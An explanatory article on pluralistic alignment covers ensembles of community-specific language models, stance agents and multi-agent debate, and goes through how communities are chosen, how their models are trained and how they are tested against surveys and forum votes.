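# Ensembles of community-specific models and multi-agent debate for diverse viewpoints

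## What an ensemble of community models is and what it is for

An ensemble of community models is a group of language models that answer a contested question together. Each member represents one community or argues for one position, and another model usually combines their contributions into a single reply. In some versions, the members discuss the question first. This approach is part of pluralistic alignment, which is research on how to make AI systems reflect the disagreements among their users instead of one averaged view.

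*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of health situations on which people hold conflicting opinions, includes the question of whether to abstain from vaccination. It lists three values that a full answer should cover: health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. A typical assistant would probably explain that vaccines are safe and effective, suggest talking to a doctor, and perhaps add that the choice is personal. That advice is sound, but it would reflect little of the reasoning of someone who refuses on religious grounds, or of a parent whose child has a weak immune system. An ensemble would put the question to several models, each trained on a different group's writing, and build the reply from their outputs. The facts about vaccine safety don't depend on which community is consulted, but people differ in how they weigh risk, freedom and what they owe to strangers.

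### The parts of an ensemble

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, chosen body of text, which shifts the model's predictions toward what that text contains. A *community model* is a language model fine-tuned on text from one community so that it answers as members of that community tend to. The *main model*, usually a larger one, reads the community models' comments and writes the final answer.

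The best-known system of this kind is *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024). Its six community models are versions of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), fine-tuned on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. The main models included Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT. In response to a question about taking down the web forum 4chan, one community model wrote that closure might drive its users to more hidden places, and the main model kept that point in its answer. Another printed example, about putting an injured animal out of its misery, is less encouraging. None of the six community models' responses opposed it outright, and the main model itself added the view that humans have no business deciding when an animal's life should end.

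A *stance agent* is an ensemble member made by prompting a general model to argue one position or play one persona, which takes less compute than training a separate model. Without the prompt, the model behaves as an ordinary assistant. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong et al., 2025) generates such personas for health questions. One is a "Public Health Steward" whose core value is collective wellbeing, whose ethical framework is utilitarianism and whose duty is to reduce harm to the population.

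### Why a single assistant settles on one view

Most assistants go through preference training. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher predicted scores. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this fits models to an "average" human preference and treats the variation between people as noise.

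The mathematics is harsher than the word "average" suggests. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard objective, which rewards high-scoring answers and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. Its best solution is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* an answer, π_base the model before preference training and *r* the reward. β is larger when the penalty for drifting from π_base is weaker. Suppose that 55 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and that π_base gives each equally often. Under the formula that reward models commonly use, the reward gap between the answers is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The trained model then gives answer A 88 per cent of the time when β is 10 and 98 per cent of the time when β is 20, which leaves only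 2 per cent for the answer that 45 annotators preferred.

Dierking and her co-authors also tested the effect directly by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side of cultural disagreements such as individualism against collectivism. Early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out test questions. With further training, they got worse at answering from the opposite side when the prompt explicitly told them to. This was mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to that side, and refusal to follow the instruction explained only a small share of the decline. A little extra training on recognising the two sides restored much of the lost ability.

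The training signal here was deliberately one-sided, while commercial models learn from a mixture of many signals, so the effect may not be the same size in them. The result still matters for choosing an ensemble's members, because a stance agent depends entirely on a general model's ability to take a position when instructed, and that ability declined.

### Three kinds of pluralism

"Reflecting diverse views" can mean several things, and a system that does well in one sense may fail in another. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three of these meanings, and most later work uses their terms.

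**Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers to a question *x*, a set written W(x), in one response. The name comes from political science, where the "Overton window" is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A response about vaccination, for example, would set out the arguments based on health, autonomy and protecting others. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance, such as a fringe claim about vaccine ingredients presented alongside well-established evidence.

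**Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from the viewpoint of a particular value or group on request. If a user asks how someone who puts bodily autonomy first would see a vaccine mandate, the model should reason from that premise without returning to its default view. But if the requested viewpoint is as broad as "conservative" or "Muslim", the model may reduce a varied group to a stereotype.

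**Distributional pluralism** means giving answers in the same proportions as a real population does. One poll question in VITAL is whether there should have been more or fewer restrictions on public activity during the coronavirus outbreak, or whether the restrictions were about right. If 50 per cent of a country said more, 30 per cent about right and 20 per cent fewer, the model's probabilities for the three options should be close to those figures. Researchers often measure the gap between the two distributions with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when they are identical. This kind of pluralism suits survey simulation but not advice, because in this example one user in five would get the least popular answer with no sign that others exist.

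Anyone making a distributional claim also has to specify the population it describes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups still reproduces the overall 50–50 split, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. Of 38 entries in their survey of the field that paired a kind of pluralism with a defined human population, 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only 4 Overton pluralism.

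An ensemble can serve any of the three because the main model can summarise all the members' comments, pick the comment that fits a request, or average the answer probabilities it produces with each comment.

### Do people really differ more than models do?

The best evidence for consulting several models comes from the Community Alignment study. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of a set of everyday chatbot requests, such as help with writing or travel, participants chose among four responses: two that leaned toward opposite ends of a value dimension, one that was balanced, and the default response from Llama 3.3 70B. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and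 religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasizing individual autonomy ("self-expression").

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. That figure is, if anything, too high, because it counts everyone who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

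Twenty-one models gave much the same kind of answer, so adding more off-the-shelf assistants to an ensemble would contribute very little, and its members have to be built to differ. But Zhang and colleagues also found that instructing a model to write four responses representing "diverse values" made the responses much more varied. Averaged across models, the share of four-response sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent. They conclude that models have learned about other values but do not default to them. If so, the study supports stance agents at least as much as fine-tuned community models.

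### The case that one model is enough

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) argues that much of the apparent loss of diversity from alignment is an illusion. Lake, Choi and Durrett compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its aligned version, Llama 2 Chat, on a set of short controversial questions, drawing five responses per question. The original model's answers averaged 37 words and mostly took one side, while the aligned model's averaged 412 words and mostly presented both. On a second set of open-ended questions, material found only in the original model's answers tended to be unhelpful. On this account, alignment combines the variety of many short answers into one long answer. If that held in general, an ensemble meant to widen coverage would have little to add.

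Later work supports part of this. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports the pattern that Lake and colleagues described. Models facing clinical dilemmas discuss the values on both sides before recommending anything, with an average coverage of 0.86 out of 1, but their recommendations stay highly consistent.

Measured coverage is much lower when people's own viewpoints set the standard. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eight models on 60 questions, with 1,208 participants representative of the US population. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1.0 means a response covered every viewpoint. These scores are most likely so far below 0.86 because the standards differ. The clinical test and the "both" label used by Lake and colleagues recognise only two sides, which a competent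 paragraph can mention, whereas people usually hold more than two positions on a public question.

The single answer's coverage also falls once the model knows the user's own belief, according to *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026). Lake and colleagues' argument does not address the other two kinds of pluralism. In their own data, the aligned model repeats the same stance from sample to sample, which is a loss of distributional pluralism. Sorensen's doctoral thesis, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), likewise finds that current instruction training (teaching a model to follow requests) makes models harder to steer and worse at matching distributions.

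A single aligned model can often give two sides of an argument, but it leaves out many of the views people hold. An ensemble could supply some of the missing views, but this gap doesn't prove that it does. Fuller coverage is also not always welcome. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval of the answer, and that long answers are harder to read.

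### Two lines of work

Community models were first used to study the communities themselves. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on 4.7 million tweets from Republican users and another on 4.7 million from Democratic users. Given the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero" and the Republican model's was "liar". The team then used the two models to predict which party's supporters felt more warmly toward each of 30 public figures and groups in a national survey, and got 97 per cent right. A keyword search of the tweets by surname got 93 per cent right, as did a much larger GPT-3 model with its best prompt, which opened with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". That is only about one fewer correct prediction out of 30. Feng and colleagues later used community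 models to help answer users' questions.

In multi-agent debate, several models read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds. The method started as a way to reduce factual and reasoning errors, a problem unrelated to diverse viewpoints. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) typically had three copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately, showed each copy the others' answers, and asked for an updated response, for two rounds. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67 per cent for a single copy to 82 per cent with debate, and on grade-school mathematics from 77 to 85 per cent.

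Du and colleagues used what they called a "consensus prompt" to make the copies revise their answers, and the copies almost always converged on one. The researchers found the models rather "agreeable" and suspected that instruction tuning or preference training was the cause. Prompts that made the copies slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. Convergence is the goal when a problem has one correct solution, but on a question like vaccination it would remove the disagreement the ensemble is meant to show.

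## Choosing the communities and drawing their boundaries

An ensemble can show only the disagreements that exist among its members, so a designer has to decide how to divide people up before training anything. There is no natural list of communities. A retired Catholic nurse in Ohio belongs to a church, an age group, a profession, a political party and perhaps a gardening forum, and each of these could have its own model. *Modular Pluralism* chose its communities by reusing text that earlier projects had sorted into groups. This saved a lot of work, but the available labels then determined which groups got a model.

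### Ways to divide people

*Modular Pluralism* has six default models, one for each combination of political leaning (left, centre or right) and medium (news or Reddit, a website made up of discussion forums called subreddits). Their training text was compiled by Feng, Park and colleagues for an earlier study of political bias, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). The news articles came from *POLITICS* (2022), which gathered coverage of US politics from 11 outlets, ranging from far left to far right, and labelled each outlet left, centre or right. For Reddit, Feng, Park and colleagues used existing lists of left-leaning and right-leaning subreddits, and treated subreddits that aren't about politics as the centre.

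This division follows the main line of conflict in American public life, but the medium also matters. Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on each collection and scored its answers to a political questionnaire on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. The Reddit text shifted the model's social position by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for the news text. The news text had the larger effect on its economic position, shifting it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61. The researchers suspect that news outlets report more on the economy while arguments on social media focus more on the culture wars. A pool built from one medium would therefore probably be lopsided.

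These labels are imprecise, though. "Right" includes both free-market libertarians and religious conservatives, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that someone can be liberal on one issue and conservative on another. The Reddit "centre" isn't a political centre, since people who post about cooking or bicycles can hold any political views.

*Modular Pluralism* also has a set of cultural models, which divide people by continent. Their training data comes from *CultureBank*, for which Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) extracted statements about how different groups behave from English-language comments on TikTok and Reddit. *Modular Pluralism* sorted these statements by continent and trained one model on each set. *CultureBank* distinguishes 730 cultural groups in its TikTok data and 1,850 in its Reddit data, including Californians, Asian Americans and international students. Sorting by continent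 loses nearly all of these distinctions and puts Japan and India in the same model.

From this text, the continental models can learn mainly about customs. In the TikTok half, about 13 per cent of the entries concern social norms and etiquette and 8 per cent concern food, while less than 1 per cent concern religious practices. Learning that Norwegian children get their sweets on Saturdays, for example, gives a model little information about how Norwegians weigh freedom against safety.

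An online forum is a more natural unit in one respect, because its members chose to join it. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) treats each subreddit as a community and uses 6,919 of them to test whether models can predict what a given subreddit's members prefer. Members of a forum share a vocabulary and reward some opinions with votes, so the text reflects norms they worked out among themselves. But many forums form around a shared interest rather than shared values. A parenting forum may well contain both sides of the argument about vaccination, and a single model of it would merge them.

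Surveys already measure the opinions of demographic groups, such as people of one age band or income level, so a designer can check a model against real answers. Wu and Bodhwani consider such attributes useful for defining and auditing a reference population, but they warn against assuming that each label has a standard viewpoint. However, very little online text includes its author's age or income, so these groups are easier to represent with surveys and personas than with fine-tuned models.

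Grouping people by religion can capture commitments about death, the body and family life that a political division misses, but it also puts devout members with people who attend twice a year. How much religion matters depends on the subject. When Lin and Wei predicted individuals' survey answers from different parts of their profiles, religion was especially informative for questions on citizenship, while social status mattered for questions on the role of government. Using the full profile gave the best predictions throughout.

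Dividing communities by a particular trait tends to help most with groups defined by that trait. In one test in *Modular Pluralism*, the system had to give the most common answer within a named group of Americans. Compared with the best alternative method, the six political models raised accuracy by 12.8 per cent for groups defined by party and by 8.9 per cent overall. With ChatGPT as the main model, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 54.0 per cent for party groups, but only from 54.6 to 55.9 per cent for religious ones. A designer should therefore start from the questions that users will ask. For a health assistant, religion may well be a better first division than party. Some designers avoid choosing communities by using a list of abstract values, but then there are no community members who could object to how they are represented.

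### Swapping one set of communities for another

*Modular Pluralism* tested the choice of communities directly, by keeping the main model fixed and changing the pool. One measure was value coverage, the share of the values on a reference list that a response expresses. The list came from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that pairs situations with the values at stake in them. Two other measures compared the system's answers with survey results, from the United States and from countries around the world. These were the results with ChatGPT as the main model:

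| Pool | Value coverage (higher is better) | Distance from US surveys (lower is better) | Distance from world surveys (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six political models | 0.290 | 0.346 | 0.316 |
| Continental models | 0.258 | 0.475 | 0.322 |
| Both together | 0.378 | 0.470 | 0.300 |

Coverage with both sets was 30 per cent higher than with the political models alone. On US surveys, however, the mixed pool did much worse than the political pool and hardly better than the continental models alone, even though it still contained all six political models. The most likely explanation is that the main model has to pick a single comment to fit the requested group, and with more to choose from, it probably picked an unsuitable one more often.

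On the world surveys, the continental models matched international opinion no better than six models trained on American politics. Combining the two sets produced a closer match than either set alone.

*Modular Pluralism* also reports the swap for Llama 2 13B, with coverage rising from 0.150 with the political pool to 0.248 when the pool includes both sets. This comparison is unreliable because the row for the political pool is identical to the results the paper gives elsewhere for the smaller Llama 2 7B. Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.294 for the 13B model with the political pool. If the other rows do belong to the 13B model, adding the continental models lowered its coverage from 0.294 to 0.248.

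So only the ChatGPT results support mixing, and even there the cause is unclear. The mixed pool was more varied, but it was also larger, because it added a model for each continent to the original six. More comments give the main model more chances to mention a listed value, whichever models wrote them. *Modular Pluralism* reports no comparison between pools of equal size.

Feng and colleagues combined versions of RoBERTa with different political leanings to detect hate speech. The combination reached a balanced accuracy of 90.2 per cent, against 88.8 for the best single version. The political differences may not explain this gain, because combining classifiers often helps even without such differences, and the study did not include a combination of classifiers that lacked them.

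Two extra runs would distinguish between the explanations. The first would compare the six political models with a mixed pool cut to six members, three of each kind. If the mixed pool does better, variety explains the gain. The second would draw two comments from each political model. If that does as well as the full mixture, training the continental models was unnecessary.

### Adding a missing community

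The American slant of the six political models shows in their results. Compared with the main model alone, they reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance from national survey answers by 25.8 per cent for the United States and 9.3 per cent for Nigeria, the largest and smallest reductions among the seven countries tested. Both figures are averages over ChatGPT and Llama 2 13B, each in an aligned and an unaligned version. For Nigeria, the distance increased only with the unaligned Llama 2 13B, from 0.274 to 0.296.

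*Modular Pluralism* then tried to fill the gap by adding a single continental model to the six. The Asian model reduced the distance by an average of 5.2 per cent for Japan and India, and the African model by 6.7 per cent for Nigeria and Kenya. Results for unrelated countries held steady.

The patching results are better evidence that variety helps than the swap is. Both patched pools had seven members, so size cannot explain why each addition helped the region it came from. But these results are about matching survey answers, so they don't show where the gain in value coverage came from.

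The improvement is also modest. With the aligned ChatGPT and the six political models, the distance for Nigeria was 0.321. A 6.7 per cent cut would bring it to about 0.30, still above the 0.288 for the United States before any patching. This is partly because the system by default averages its members' answer distributions equally, so a seventh member contributes one-seventh of the result. A designer could give that member more weight, but someone would need the authority to decide that.

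### Where boundaries go wrong

Even a sensible division leaves disagreement inside each group. In *CultureBank*, the statement that tipping is not common in Australia has an agreement level of 0.5, meaning that half of the underlying comments supported it. Shi and colleagues recorded these levels to avoid presenting customs as uniform. Yet they prompted the model that summarised the comments to keep only the "dominating opinion" where comments conflicted. The disagreement therefore appears only in the agreement level, and a community model trained on the statement alone would learn that tipping is uncommon in Australia without learning that the comments were divided.

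*CommunityBench* gives a rough idea of how much disagreement a forum contains. Each of its questions offers about four comments from a subreddit, with each one's popularity estimated from votes. Lin and Wei measured the spread of support with entropy, which is 0 bits when one comment has all the support and 2 bits when four comments share it equally. The average was 1.54 bits, slightly less than three equally popular comments would give.

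The benchmark probably overstates the real division within a forum, because it deliberately selected contrasting comments and its estimate adds the same number of assumed upvotes to every option, which evens out the shares. People also upvote jokes, not only views they agree with. Still, a forum model that always gives the same answer would leave out the views of a good part of its forum. The designer can split the forum or draw several comments from its model instead of one.

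Overlap between groups causes a different problem. Suppose a pool has one model for women and one for Muslims. A Muslim woman then counts twice and a man who isn't Muslim doesn't count at all, so an average of the two models doesn't represent any actual population. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the usual weighted average works only when the groups don't overlap and together include everyone. A designer also can't recover the views of Muslim women by blending the two models, because Muslim women may hold different opinions from both Muslim men and other women.

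Defining a separate group for every combination of demographic traits soon leaves too few people in each group to estimate their opinions reliably. For example, dividing a survey of 1,000 people by two sexes, four age bands and five religions makes 40 groups with an average of 25 people each. For a group of 25, an estimate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, compared with 3 points for the whole sample. A designer can easily mistake noise that large for a distinctive group opinion.

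Some communities produce little text, however one defines them. Lin and Wei gave general models a description of each forum and asked them to predict its preferences, and the models were markedly less accurate for forums with few subscribers. *CultureBank* discards any cluster with fewer than five comments, so the smallest groups can be left out. The clusters it keeps may still be based on few comments, as with the entry that Alabamians enjoy riding in the back of a truck, which has an agreement level of 1.0.

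For sparse survey data, Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which pulls a small group's estimate toward that of the larger population. A designer could similarly take the model of a larger, related community and fine-tune it on the small community's data. This makes the result more stable, but it also makes the small community look more like the larger one.

A large corpus can also misrepresent a community, because it records whoever posts rather than the community's members as a whole. Shi and colleagues found their TikTok material through tags such as "#cultureshock", and they acknowledge that people often post when something has surprised them, so ordinary life is underrepresented. The comments are in English, and some describe a country from the outside. One entry, for example, is about Americans in France who are surprised by electricity bills and driving habits. Filing that entry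 under Europe would train the European model on visitors' reactions.

The political collections have a similar gap. Journalists and editors write the news, and their readers may not agree with them. Feng and colleagues also used a classifier to remove hateful posts, a reasonable precaution that nevertheless makes each community look politer than it is.

Communities also change over time. Feng and colleagues split their collections at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump became president, and trained separate models on the earlier and later text. The models trained on later text were usually further from the political centre. Unexpectedly, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on the earlier ones. The news articles run from January 2000 to June 2021, so a "right-leaning news" model trained on the full period mixes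 two decades of shifting positions and includes no community text from the years since.

### Testing a division

A designer can check much of this before training any models, provided that a survey covers the groups in question. For a yes-or-no item, let *p* be the share of all respondents who say yes, *p_g* the share within group *g*, and *w_g* that group's share of the population. The total variation then splits into two parts:

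$$p(1-p) \;=\; \sum_g w_g\,p_g(1-p_g) \;+\; \sum_g w_g\,(p_g-p)^2$$

The first sum is disagreement within the groups and the second is disagreement between them. Suppose two groups of equal size answer yes at rates of 70 and 30 per cent. The total disagreement is 0.25, of which 0.04, or 16 per cent, is between the groups. The other 84 per cent is within them, even though most people would call a 40-point gap a deep divide.

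The designer can run this calculation for party, religion, region and age on the same items to see which division best separates people on the subjects the ensemble will handle. A division with more groups tends to score higher by chance. Splitting 1,000 people at random into 40 groups would put about 4 per cent of the variation between groups, so the designer should compare each division with random groups of the same sizes.

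Questions on which the groups agree are just as useful. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a model that invents differences on such questions is amplifying stereotypes. If Democrats and Republicans give nearly the same answers to a survey question but their two community models give opposite ones, the models are exaggerating the divide between the groups. A similar check can detect change over time. Researchers can train one version of a community's model on older text and another on recent text, then see whether their answers differ by more than those of two neighbouring communities' models.

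Once the ensemble is running, the designer can remove one member at a time and measure how much coverage falls. One of the remaining members should supply a second comment to keep the number of comments constant. Otherwise the effects of variety and size are mixed together, as they were in the swap experiment.

If two members are near duplicates, removing either one will make almost no difference, but removing both might make a large one, so removing pairs is worth testing too. A member whose removal makes no difference may still contribute something missing from the reference list of values, so the designer should read that member's comments before dropping it.

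## Training a model to speak for one community

After choosing the communities, the designer collects text from each one and trains a separate model on it. The training is fairly routine, but it is much harder to find out whether a model speaks for its community.

### Collecting the text

A designer first has to decide whose writing represents the community. Jiang and colleagues, who built the Republican and Democratic models described earlier, started with about a million active US Twitter users and inferred their parties from the politicians they followed. Users counted as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republicans, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republicans and no Democrats. This produced about 183,000 Democrats and 72,000 Republicans. The team deleted links, dropped tweets of fewer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and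 cut the Democratic set to the size of the Republican one. They stopped collecting tweets on 10 April 2020, when the survey they planned to test the models against began.

These rules favour committed partisans. A voter who follows politicians from both parties, or no politicians at all, contributes nothing to either model.

Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, identified communities from users' behaviour. They gathered 2.6 million tweets about dieting and body image, linked users who retweeted one another, and looked for dense clusters. They found six communities, including keto dieters, people who promote eating disorders and people who criticise diet culture. To clean the text, they kept at most 10,000 tweets per community, selecting those an existing language model could predict best. This removes gibberish, but probably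 also some posts from the least typical members.

### The training objective

The designer then picks a starting model, or checkpoint. *Modular Pluralism* used Mistral-7B-Instruct (version 0.2 according to the main text, 0.1 according to the appendix), which can already respond to a request such as "comment on this situation". The GPT-2 models that Jiang and colleagues trained could only continue a sentence. But instruction tuning also gives a model the habits of an assistant. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that base models, which haven't had this tuning, are better suited to writing text as members of a group would.

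Training adjusts the checkpoint's weights to make the community's text more predictable. For community *i*, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta) \;=\; -\sum_{d \in D_i}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T_d} \log p_\theta\big(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}\big)$$

Here *D_i* is the community's collection of text, *d* is one passage in it, and *T_d* is the number of tokens in that passage. *w_t* is the token at position *t*, and *p_θ* is the probability that a model with weights *θ* gives that token after seeing the ones before it. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

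The sum runs over tokens, not people. Someone who posts 500 times has roughly 500 times the influence of someone who posts once.

*Modular Pluralism* made one pass through each collection in pieces of 128 tokens, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of one millionth. It used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Jiang and colleagues made ten passes and adjusted the whole model. This heavier training led their models to repeat the training data. When they prompted the models with phrases such as "Joe Biden is the", 65 per cent of the Republican model's tweets and 70 per cent of the Democratic model's already appeared in that data. They recommend fewer passes to reduce repetition.

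Training on raw posts can also damage a model's ability to follow instructions. To guard against this, Chu and colleagues turned each tweet into the answer to a request, such as "What would you tweet?", and mixed in 52,000 general examples of instructions with good responses. Training a Llama 3 model this way took about three hours per community on four high-end graphics processors.

It's still worth checking how the trained model handles ordinary requests. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*. The model stayed coherent, but it ended about one in three short stories too early and told jokes without their punchlines. A community model with a similar fault might state a position without giving any reasons, which would leave the main model little information to use.

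### What the training can and cannot teach

Vocabulary, favourite topics and frequently repeated stances all help to predict the next word in a community's text, so the model learns them. It can also learn the reasons members give, if they give them often enough. *Modular Pluralism* limits this by splitting the training text into 128-token pieces of about a hundred words each, so the model sees a full-page newspaper argument only in fragments.

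The difficulty comes with questions that the corpus doesn't cover. Suppose a religious forum discusses fasting and schooling at length but never mentions vaccines. A model trained on it will still answer a question about vaccination, probably in the forum's vocabulary and with appeals to its usual authorities, but the argument may come from what the original checkpoint learned about religious people in general. Members might agree with the argument or find it absurd, and a reader couldn't tell which from the wording.

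Chu and colleagues tested their models on topics that were rare in the training tweets. An annotator who knew these communities compared 300 pairs of generated tweets, one from a fine-tuned model and one from a model that had only seen examples in its prompt. The annotator judged the fine-tuned model's tweet closer to the community in 248 pairs, using criteria such as slang, recurring themes and capitalisation. The comparison somewhat favoured the fine-tuned models, since most of them had trained on 10,000 tweets, while the prompt held 250, each cut off at 20 tokens. The result is good evidence that training carries a community's manner over to new topics, but it provides little evidence about whether members would accept the reasoning. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that predictions on unseen topics may not match what members would say.

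### Testing against a survey

Jiang and colleagues had each model complete phrases about 30 people and groups 1,000 times. A sentiment classifier scored every completion as negative, neutral or positive (−1, 0 or 1), and they used the average as a measure of the community's attitude toward each person or group. They then checked whether the model with the higher average belonged to the party whose supporters gave the higher rating in the American National Election Studies (ANES) survey.

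The 97 per cent accuracy reported earlier is less impressive than it looks. Democrats gave the higher rating on 21 of the 30 items, so answering "Democrats" every time would score 70 per cent. The test also doesn't account for how far apart the two groups' ratings were. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt, and was 85 per cent when the prompt gave only the name, without "is the".

One comparison supports using separate models. When the team fine-tuned a single GPT-2 on both parties' tweets and prompted it to take one side with an opening such as "As a Democrat", its accuracy was between 38 and 53 per cent. They suspect that the mixed tweets cancelled out the feelings the model was supposed to learn. The problem may be limited to very small models, since the much larger GPT-3 did well with the same kind of opening.

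Both community models rated Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination, quite highly. In the survey, however, Democrats ranked him 11th out of 16 public figures and Republicans ranked him 8th. He ranked 1st among Democrats and 3rd among Republicans in a keyword search of the training tweets. The models had therefore learned their corpus correctly, but the corpus didn't represent the parties.

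### Testing against forum votes

*CommunityBench* has 12,149 test items. Lin and Wei gave each model a written profile of a forum and set it four tasks: pick the comment the forum preferred, predict how support was divided among the comments, identify the forum from its pattern of support, and write a reply in the forum's style. These are some of the results:

| Model | Preferred comment (% correct) | Order of support (1 is perfect, 0 is random) | Error in predicted shares (lower is better) | Forum identified (% correct) | Style rating (higher is better) |
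|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 31.4 | 0.04 | 0.149 | 48.6 | −301 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3 | 0.11 | 0.183 | 73.8 | −57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3 | 0.15 | 0.136 | 82.3 | 206 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 0.01 | 0.113 | 29.2 | 812 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6 | 0.14 | 0.131 | 84.3 | 256 |
| Grok-4 | 37.3 | 0.17 | 0.114 | 82.2 | 479 |

Each question had about four comments, so random guessing would pick the preferred one roughly 25 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the 17 models, picked it 40 per cent of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

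GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 score much higher at identifying the forum, but they mostly recognise it from its topics and wording rather than from the pattern of support. When Lin and Wei hid that pattern, GPT-4o kept 92 per cent of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94 per cent.

DeepSeek-R1's results show the risk of relying on any single score. It had the smallest error in predicted shares, yet its ordering of the comments was close to random. Giving every comment a nearly equal share would produce that combination. It also had by far the highest style rating, which came from three language models that Lin and Wei had told to judge tone, style and communication habits. A model could rate highly on these criteria by imitating how a forum writes while getting its opinions wrong. One of the judges, GPT-4o, had also written the profiles the replies were meant to match.

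All 17 were general models working from a description, not community models, so the table measures what a stance agent can do. Lin and Wei fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on preferences from many forums together. It predicted individuals' survey answers better than prompting with demographic details did, but they report no *CommunityBench* scores for it. The most important open question for this method is whether a model trained on one forum would pick that forum's preferred comment more than 40 per cent of the time.

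Predicting how a community will react to something specific is a tougher test. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, gave two Gemini models 2020 news stories about the coronavirus and compared the models' comments with the top-voted comments in 207 Reddit forums. Naming the forum in the prompt brought the models' comments much closer to each forum's overall attitude, but helped far less on individual stories. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the tone of a real comment on 31 per cent of stories without the forum's name and 34 per cent with it. The name improved the match for 95 forums and worsened it for 75. These were prompted models too, but a fine-tuned one could fail in the same way, by learning a forum's average mood and applying it to everything.

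### The fidelity objection

Jo's main criticism of *Modular Pluralism* is that it assumes each community model represents its population well, which Jo calls "a strong and difficult-to-test assumption". *Modular Pluralism* scores the main model's final answers but doesn't test whether, for example, the right-leaning news model answers as readers of right-leaning news would.

Good results for the whole ensemble can't settle this, because the members' errors can cancel out, as in the earlier example of the two swapped groups. Two models that exaggerate their communities' views in opposite directions can also produce the right average.

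The best reply is to compare each community model directly with survey answers from its community, on questions the model hasn't seen. *CommunityLM* did a simple version of this, and a stricter version would compare the full distribution of answers. If the model fails, the designer can also train on the survey answers themselves, which is Jo's alternative. Jo fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to reproduce the share of respondents who chose each option in surveys of Americans. The error measure counts how much probability would have to move between options, and how far, to match the survey. On new questions it averaged 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Training on one topic nearly always helped with others, especially related ones such as politics and trust in institutions.

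This check works only where surveys exist. Pollsters record party and religion, but hardly anyone surveys the members of a particular forum. Chu and colleagues point out that surveys are expensive for marginalised or hard-to-reach groups, and that stigma can bias answers on subjects like mental health. The models that are hardest to check are therefore often those for the communities that would benefit most from having one.

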